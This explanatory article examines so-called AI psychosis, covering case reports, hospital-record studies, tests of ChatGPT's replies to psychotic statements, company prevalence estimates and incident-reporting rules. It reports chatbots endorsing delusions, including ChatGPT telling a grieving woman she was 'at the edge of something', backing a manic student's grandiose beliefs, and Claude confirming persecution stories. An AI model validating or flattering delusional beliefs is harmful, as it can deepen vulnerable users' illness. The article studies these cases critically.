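She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. Some of its replies were cautious, and it told her it could never replace him. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

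Doctors stopped the patient's methylphenidate, reduced her venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted methylphenidate and venlafaxine, and she went back to using ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother. She now also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital for three days.

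The relapse is hard to count as a positive rechallenge, in which a harm returns on re-exposure, because the stimulant, the antidepressant, the lost sleep and ChatGPT all came back within three months, and Ms. A was no longer taking the antipsychotic. ChatGPT was also by then running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that her new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They are more confident that the chatbot contributed to the first episode, because the chat logs show it helping the delusion to form. An assessor using the WHO-UMC categories for drug reactions would probably still call the link "possible", since sleep loss and a stimulant could also explain the illness.

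The second patient's illness had fewer competing explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties in Denmark with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually began discussing personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

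He entered hospital voluntarily, though staff later gave him benzodiazepines (sedatives) against his will. A physical examination found nothing wrong. The mania faded after he went home, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Even here the chatbot may not have been the cause. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, even in people with no family history, so he might have become manic anyway. His chatbot use may also have been an early symptom. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, illustrates this in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* with a patient of his who has bipolar disorder and takes a lot of showers when manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. A chatbot is available at any hour to someone who sleeps little and can't stop talking. Seven good months don't show that the chatbot was the cause, because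 people with bipolar disorder are often well for longer than that between episodes.

Other published cases have an obvious competing cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but who had become manic after taking a substance. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also reports psychosis about AI alongside substance-induced psychosis.

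*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of her ancestors and of politicians, but she also had a fever, a racing heart and confusion that came and went. Her doctors were right to investigate her extensively for physical illness, because a doctor who looked no further than the chat log in such a case could miss a treatable brain infection.

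A chatbot can also cause psychosis more simply, by giving harmful advice. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide poisoning is a long-known condition, so the product caused harm without causing a new disorder.

### Searching hospital records

Case reports cannot show how often any of this happens, so two teams have searched the records of whole health services.

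The first study was Østergaard's own. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) covered 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read these notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and agreed on 38 patients.

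Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had problems with eating, such as using a chatbot to count calories. The rest had various complaints, including mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety. Psychosis therefore made up less than a third of the cases of possible harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

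A note counted if chatbot use had potentially contributed to symptoms, and even a delusion about a chatbot was enough. Nobody can tell from a note how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. But staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed patients who never mentioned them. Potentially harmful use appeared in the notes more often over time, but Østergaard, quoted in Aarhus University's *New research*, attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He believes the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, though his data cannot show how many more there are.

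The second team, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), used a narrower definition in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched notes written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. From 215,712 patients in mental health care, they selected those with a psychotic disorder diagnosis and AI-related keywords in their notes. Two raters read the notes, removed chance matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. A third researcher settled disagreements.

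| | AI-associated psychosis | AI-themed delusions | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the notes describe | Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | AI as part of a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | Ordinary use, such as finding recipes |
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
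| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |

The 28 patients in the first group make up 0.013% of all mental health patients at Vanderbilt, or about one in 7,700. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, because the total also includes people treated for other conditions.

The middle group, who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, was as large as the first group, whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. Evidently AI can supply the content of a delusion, as reality television did, even if the patient never uses a chatbot. Counting the middle group as cases too would have doubled the apparent size of the problem.

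The main finding is the high share of first episodes. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News Alert's *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people whose psychosis is just starting find their experiences strange and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will supply. This is plausible, but doctors probably also question new patients more thoroughly than those they have known for years, and so hear more about chatbots. Age might explain part of the gap between the first two groups, but not the gap with the neutral group, whose members were nearly as young.

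People who have a first psychotic episode may already have a history of other psychiatric illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. At least five of the 17 first-episode patients had therefore apparently been in hospital for some other condition.

Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases entered the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. They say their design cannot establish causation. The timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o played a role, because more than half of the study period came after its release, chatbot use was growing fast, and by 2025 doctors had read about AI psychosis in the newspapers. The notes mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the cases, and GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model in the last months of the study.

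An earlier version of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". It is real in the sense that doctors describe it in their notes. But to judge whether the chatbot made these 28 people worse, the raters at this single hospital relied on another clinician's account and a rating system that nobody has validated.

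### What part the chatbot played

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using a scheme from Flathers, Roux and Torous (2026), in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, explains the four roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*

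| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it | A person who was unlikely to fall ill does so after starting to use a chatbot | 3 |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | A chatbot encourages a user's plan to kill someone | 0 |
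| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | A person developing schizophrenia thinks the chatbot has supernatural powers | 6 |

One Vanderbilt case fitted none of the roles. The example of a co-author comes from the real case of a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin.

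The roles matter because they imply different remedies. If the chatbot is only the object of a delusion, taking it away will probably not stop the person from developing schizophrenia, but it might help a good deal if the chatbot is keeping them awake and isolated.

The scheme is harder to apply because its four roles can overlap. "Object" describes what a delusion is about, while "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe what caused it or made it worse. Ms. A's case could fit all four. She had her first psychosis while using a chatbot, she already tended toward magical thinking, the chatbot helped build the story about her brother, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her.

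Researchers have also applied the definitions differently. Torous defines an amplifier as worsening symptoms in someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were past their first episode, yet the raters called 18 cases amplifiers, so at least seven of those had no such history. Under Torous's definition, those cases would belong in another category, perhaps "catalyst". The finding that chatbots rarely start psychosis therefore depends partly on when the raters thought the first symptoms had begun, which is difficult to establish from notes. The raters may also have found no "co-author" cases because doctors' summaries seldom record how a conversation developed.

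### The name, and the wave that never came

Torous treats psychosis, and when he read about "AI psychosis" he expected a wave of such patients at his clinic, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came. He considers chatbots a very rare catalyst and says patients are not arriving at hospital saying that AI caused their illness.

That last observation proves little, because a man who thinks a chatbot has revealed his destiny does not believe that he is ill, let alone that the chatbot made him so. The Vanderbilt researchers, however, began their study after seeing more patients with delusions about AI. Torous's experience is good evidence against an epidemic, but not against a rare harm. Vanderbilt's 28 cases in more than three years come to fewer than one a month at a very large medical centre, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none.

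He also objects to the name because people now apply it whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures any cases where a chatbot really has made someone psychotic. Sarma dislikes it because it implies that AI directly causes the psychosis, and prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep the popular term but call it provisional. They note a problem with the word "psychosis", since most accounts describe delusions and far fewer describe hallucinations or disordered thinking, which are also common in psychotic illness.

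Sarma's term is better for a patient's notes, but it does not solve Torous's problem, because "associated" is even easier to apply to everyone. Torous would like doctors to ask whether the chatbot was the catalyst. But Paul Appelbaum, the Columbia University psychiatrist who spoke for the DSM's steering committee, told Live Science that in an individual case it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

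### How ChatGPT replies to psychotic statements

If chatbots worsen delusions by agreeing with them, they should respond badly to people who express delusions. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested this in August 2025. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychotic symptoms might make, based on a standard interview for psychosis risk, and 79 neutral statements of similar length and wording. They gave all 158 statements to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous default; and the free version. Clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

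| Version | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic than for neutral prompts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9 times higher | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o | 14 times higher | 6 to 37 |
| Free version | 43 times higher | 18 to 113 |

These are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in how often something happens. If 5% of the replies to neutral prompts were less than fully appropriate, odds 43 times higher would mean 69% of the replies to psychotic prompts were, which is about 14 times the share. That would still be a very poor result, and *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that the rates would be unacceptable in a clinical setting.

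GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version. This matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, as JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* points out, and so to use the free version. The results for GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o overlap too much to show that GPT-4o, the model with the worst reputation, was more dangerous than its successor.

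The comparison with neutral prompts shows that ChatGPT has difficulty handling psychotic statements, but people do too. Shen and colleagues did not compare its replies with a friend's, or with what the same person would have found through a search engine. A good reply should also recognise the symptoms, avoid reinforcing them and suggest help, among other things. The overall rating combines different mistakes, such as missing the need for help and endorsing a delusion. OpenAI had already replaced the tested versions by the time the results appeared. Each rating concerned a reply to one statement, whereas the people in the case reports had talked to their chatbots for hours or weeks.

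### Who talks to chatbots most

To study chatbot users, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through an online research platform in July 2025 and analysed answers from 952 of them. Of these, 28% scored at elevated risk of psychosis on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they cause. Far fewer will ever become psychotic. A high score means only that a clinical assessment is more likely to find a risk.

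People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more.

| Among those who had used AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 9.5% |
| Usually spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13% | 10% |

The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, which casts some doubt on the idea that long conversations are the main danger. The high-risk group were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. When given statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as having paranoid thoughts about it or using it to support grandiose beliefs, between 13% and 31% of this group agreed with each one.

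Buck and Maheux surveyed each person only once, so they cannot tell whether distress or heavy chatbot use came first. Distressed people may turn to chatbots for company, heavy use may increase distress, or loneliness may lead to both. Someone who reports odd experiences on one questionnaire is also likely to report them on the next. But the survey does show that many of the people who would be most vulnerable if chatbots can worsen psychosis are among the heaviest users.

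### How a chatbot might make someone worse

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how vulnerability, sycophancy and long use could combine. A person begins with ordinary tasks, finds the chatbot helpful and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. Loneliness or stress prolongs the conversations. Because the chatbot does not seem to judge, the person confides unusual ideas, which it endorses and sometimes supports with invented facts. The person becomes fixed on one theme, sleeps less and sees fewer people who might disagree. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that an unrecognised illness can also come first, drive the chatbot use and then get worse because of it.

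Researchers have separate evidence for several of these steps. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a study in which leading models validated users 50% more than people did. Bergson and colleagues mention simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant, a later OpenAI model, was more likely to challenge delusional premises. Companies can evidently change this behaviour. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' impression that a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. If so, single-message tests will miss much of the risk.

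The argument depends on a chatbot's agreement making a person's delusion stronger or longer-lasting than it would otherwise have been. None of these studies measured that effect, and Dohnány and colleagues produced their feedback loop between two language models. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles on all kinds of harm and describes those on AI psychosis as proposing possible links. Kumari and Otermans, psychologists at Brunel University of London, write that chatbot psychosis "is no longer just a hypothesis". That is fair if they mean that such patients exist. *The Parallel Consultation* is more accurate about the cause, concluding that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots bring on or worsen psychosis.

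Mania may need a different explanation. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard doubts that support for false beliefs is the main way a chatbot could trigger it. He suggests four other ways: the chatbot may boost an already elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage sexual preoccupation, or keep the person awake. Keeping someone awake requires no sycophancy, and an absorbing video game could do it for just as long. Making a chatbot less agreeable would therefore not remove this risk if people still talked to it all night. Both Ms. A and the Danish student had symptoms of mania, so the distinction could matter for many patients now described as having AI psychosis.

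Chat logs are dated, so they could help establish the order of events. Sarma's group in San Francisco is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which the researchers will compare with what they know of each patient's mental health (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). If odd beliefs usually appear in the user's messages before the chatbot has endorsed anything, the chatbot is unlikely to have started them. Logs still cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. To study that, Østergaard recommends controlled experiments that vary how a chatbot behaves (reported in Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

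### A new disorder or a trigger for old ones

The table compares the evidence on AI-associated psychosis with the American Psychiatric Association's six requirements for a proposed diagnosis. This comparison doesn't require settling the cause.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A mental disorder | Delusions and mania with clear disability | Nothing |
| Evidence of validity | Case reports and a high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt | Family studies, long follow-up, and a distinctive course or response to treatment |
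| Reliable criteria | Vanderbilt raters agreed on 86% of group assignments and 83% of roles | Agreed criteria that clinicians have tested on patients |
| Clinical value | A reason to ask patients about chatbots | Evidence that a diagnosis would achieve more than the question does |
| Little overlap with existing diagnoses | No good evidence | Patients whom existing diagnoses do not fit |
| More benefit than harm | No direct evidence | Some estimate of how often the label would hide a drug reaction, an infection or bipolar disorder |

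The proposal would fail most clearly because it overlaps with existing diagnoses. All 28 Vanderbilt patients already had a diagnosis, including seven with bipolar disorder, seven with schizophrenia and eight with unspecified psychosis, a category for patients whose illness is not yet clear. Ms. A's doctors also diagnosed unspecified psychosis, and the Danish patient had a manic episode of a kind psychiatrists have treated for generations.

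AI-associated psychosis is better understood as known disorders that chatbot use may trigger or aggravate, as lost sleep and stimulants can. There is stronger evidence that chatbot use aggravates these disorders than that it triggers them. Doctors can record chatbot use alongside the ordinary diagnosis and ask about it again when the patient recovers.

Follow-up could still change this view. If patients regularly recovered after giving up chatbots, without long-term medication, and then stayed well for years, psychiatrists would have early evidence of a distinct condition. The Danish patient's first seven months would fit both that pattern and an ordinary manic episode.

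## Where reports of chatbot harm go now

A doctor who suspects that a pill has made a patient psychotic can report it to a drug regulator, but has no comparable body to tell if the suspected cause is a chatbot. Reports of chatbot harm go to newspapers, volunteers and AI companies, and sometimes to a government office.

The table compares the main channels, including whether anyone counts the users. The reports on varenicline also lacked that number.

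| Channel | Who reports, and what prompts it | What a report must contain | Who analyses it | Are users counted? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Journalists, when a user, relative or lawyer comes forward | Nothing fixed | Nobody routinely | No | The story |
| Incident collections | Volunteers, families or software, often after a news story | Little beyond a link or a personal account | Editors or software | No | Summaries and links |
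| AI companies' own data | Software, when a conversation fits a written description | The conversation itself | Company staff | Yes | Occasional percentages |
| EU rules for the most advanced models | The company, when it has good reason to think its model led to serious harm | Nine items, including the harm, the events before it and the cause | The EU's AI Office | Not required | Reports need not be published |
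| California's companion chatbot law | The operator, once a year from July 2027 | The number of referrals to crisis services, and safety procedures | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Not required | The yearly figures |

### News reports

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for stories about specific people whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. Their paper, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, covers 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) reported a death by suicide and 12 (20%) a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Twenty-one articles were about minors, and 19 of those described a death.

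These figures count articles, although the review's abstract calls them cases. If ten newspapers cover the same teenager's death, that death is counted ten times. The percentages therefore do not show what share of the 36 people died.

The articles also lacked most of the information a drug-safety assessor would want. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, while police or medical documents were the main evidence in only one. More than half of the 71 articles did not report whether the person had a psychiatric history, and only four mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

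The search went back to November 2022, but every article it found was published between September 2025 and January 2026. It missed all earlier coverage, including mid-2025 accounts of people losing touch with reality. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A death is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a delusion from which someone recovers, so lawsuits probably influenced which cases newspapers covered.

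Clinic records show a very different pattern. Delusions were more common than suicidal thoughts or self-harm among the Danish patients whose notes suggested possible harm, and most of the Vanderbilt patients were well past their teens.

Much of this contrast comes from where the researchers looked. Someone who dies without ever seeing a psychiatrist leaves no psychiatric notes, and the Vanderbilt team examined only patients with a psychotic disorder. Newspapers rarely cover a person who goes home well after two weeks in hospital. Neither psychiatric notes nor news reports can show whether chatbots contribute to more suicides or more psychosis. Newspapers were faster, though, and described chatbot delusions before most of the case reports appeared in medical journals.

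### Incident collections

Several organisations try to collect scattered reports in searchable databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an online monitor that groups news articles about the same event. An AI system generates a summary of each event and an explanation of whether it is an "incident", in which harm occurred, or a "hazard", in which harm could have occurred. The OECD says the entries do not represent its official views.

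A study can also be recorded as an incident. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* covers the Danish search of hospital records. According to the entry's AI-written explanation, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers had found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have contributed to their symptoms, but their method could not show that it had contributed. The claim about suicides probably comes from other parts of the news coverage, such as the legal actions that the entry also mentions.

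The entry therefore presents a possible contribution as a direct cause. It also groups 38 patients into one incident, so anyone counting incidents would undercount the patients. A hurried reader could instead overcount them, because the summary opens with the 54,000 patients whose records the researchers searched and never mentions the 38.

Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, groups more than 30 articles from the last days of December 2025. Most retell a single Wall Street Journal story about psychiatrists' patients, in languages from Serbian to Chinese. Grouping these is sensible because it keeps one story from looking like many incidents, but the entry also includes a guide to connecting ChatGPT to other apps and an article about a man who became anxious after relying on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The man's case appears to be separate,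 and it is easy to miss among the other articles.

The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The editors should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still depend mainly on what journalists choose to cover.

The Human Line Project collects accounts directly from users and families. Étienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded it in 2025 after someone close to him was hospitalized following intense chatbot use. It is the nearest equivalent to the spontaneous reports that drug regulators receive, because it can learn about people whom no journalist has interviewed. However, those who contact it usually suspect a chatbot already, and no regulator requires them to supply medical details.

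Families and users can also hand over chat logs, which show how a chatbot behaved. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of such conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the users in the study were delusional, the analysis cannot show how often other people receive similar replies.

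### OpenAI's estimates

AI companies know how many people use their chatbots, and they hold the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed possible signs of three problems. The last column below is based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users per week |
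|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one user can show signs of several problems, so adding them would give too high a total.

To produce figures like these, a company first writes a detailed description of the signs of each problem. OpenAI asked outside mental health experts to review its descriptions. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, then compares conversations with the descriptions and flags those that seem to match. No company could have people read hundreds of millions of conversations a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few OpenAI reviewers who read disturbing ChatGPT messages could not keep pace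 even with those.

When a problem is rare, many of the people a classifier flags will not have it, even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose 400 of a million users reveal psychosis or mania in their messages. The classifier catches 300 of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, about 400 people. The company would then report that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, although more than half of those 700 people had neither. If the error rate doubled to 0.08%, the reported share would rise to 0.11% without anyone else becoming ill.

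These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's classifier may be better or worse. But OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its results significantly, and that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It also warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with those it has published.

A flagged conversation isn't enough to diagnose the user, who may be writing a novel, asking about a sick brother or joking. A psychiatrist would ask how long the beliefs had lasted, whether the person had slept or taken drugs, and what relatives had noticed, and would check for physical illness, but the classifier has only what the user typed. It also misses people who keep their strangest beliefs to themselves.

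OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure does not measure how well the classifier identifies people who are ill. Even if the classifier correctly flags someone as ill, that does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, because people with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else.

Companies can measure a chatbot's replies much more directly. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 27% was not the earlier version's usual success rate. The improvement suggests that the company changed how the model responds to distress, but the test did not measure whether fewer people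 became ill.

OpenAI's later publications have focused on chatbot replies and safety features. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of how many showed signs of illness. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, reported more than a billion weekly users and introduced a public test of how AI models respond in mental health conversations. If the 2025 percentage of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania had not changed, a billion weekly users would include 700,000 people with such signs.

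### Anthropic's study of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

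A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or provided made-up information during the conversation. About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) received this rating. In some, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

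Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed signs of illness in a week. Anthropic estimated the share of conversations that contained a bad reply, whether or not the user was ill, since an invented fact can also mislead a healthy person.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of human reviewers and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that reviewers rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" counts as agreement. The estimated share of severe conversations could therefore be quite inaccurate despite this high agreement.

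The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people may act on a belief without telling Claude. But the figure could also be too high, because an AI model made these judgements too and nobody could check them with the users.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. A button for reporting harm would probably miss many of these conversations, because users who are pleased that Claude believes them see no reason to complain.

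Such conversations also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but say that the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed. They published the instructions they gave the AI models, so other researchers can examine the definitions, but the conversations are private. Neither company's estimates include what happened to users after their conversations ended.

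### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, and the more detailed one does not normally cover a general chatbot. That duty, set out in *Article 73* (Future of Life Institute), applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The maker must report a death within 10 days of learning of it, and most other serious incidents within 15. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, serious harm to health includes any condition that requires a hospital stay, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A psychotic episode that required one could therefore qualify if the system involved were high-risk.

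Even makers of high-risk systems have almost no legal duty to report harm yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Council of the EU, 2026). The reporting duty is in a different chapter and was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers almost no systems until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect.

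The other duty does cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it applies to the models behind them. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Article 55 requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most advanced models on the market) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

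A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly covers serious harm to mental health. A company that signs the code must report such harm within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 days for a death. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm, even indirectly, is enough to require a report. The report must cover the harm, the events leading up to it, the model's outputs, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns, including near misses. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

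Companies that sign also agree to look for incidents in news stories, police reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report harm. As written, these commitments are the closest thing to drug-safety reporting that exists for a general chatbot. The July amendments could make them more useful. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises chatbots that companies build on their own models, so one office could compare incidents from several large companies.

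It still has several weaknesses as a way to detect psychiatric harm:

- The company decides whether its model is reasonably likely to have contributed. The code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company facing lawsuits may still be reluctant to put its suspicions in writing.
- The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. A small companion app that uses a less advanced model could fall outside them.
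- The code does not require a company to state how many people use the model, or whether the person harmed had been ill before.
- The AI Office must protect confidential information, and the code does not require anyone to publish the incident reports. Doctors might never learn that the office had received several similar ones.

### Device rules in Britain and the United States

Britain has stricter reporting rules for mental health software if its maker says it is for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats such software as a medical device, and device manufacturers must report serious incidents. Stronger rules on monitoring devices after they go on sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025.

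The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives therapy chatbots as an example and mentions replies that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. It also cites a review that found only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported harms in their main publication, so harms are poorly documented even for products designed as treatments. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant has no such duty to report harms, even if many of its customers use it as a therapist.

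In the United States, the FDA makes a similar distinction. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the agency, but a general assistant is not a medical device merely because people confide in it. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

### State laws and the courts

American states have begun to regulate chatbots directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One user's psychosis would not count as such an incident, because the law is aimed at catastrophes, such as an attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and at models that escape their developers' control.

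Another California law, SB 243, took effect at the same time and covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but a general assistant that remembers its users and chats warmly with them could arguably be covered. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, so no reports are due yet.

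The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are suicidal, if the chatbot gains users or if the company makes the chatbot more cautious. The law does not require operators to count delusions or mania. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal messages and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person, but it does not require operators to report incidents.

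In the United States, lawsuits may reveal more about individual cases than any reporting law. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Courts can order a company to hand over chat logs, and families can supply medical records. But lawsuits cover only people who find a lawyer, and a settlement may keep the evidence private.

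### One patient in every channel

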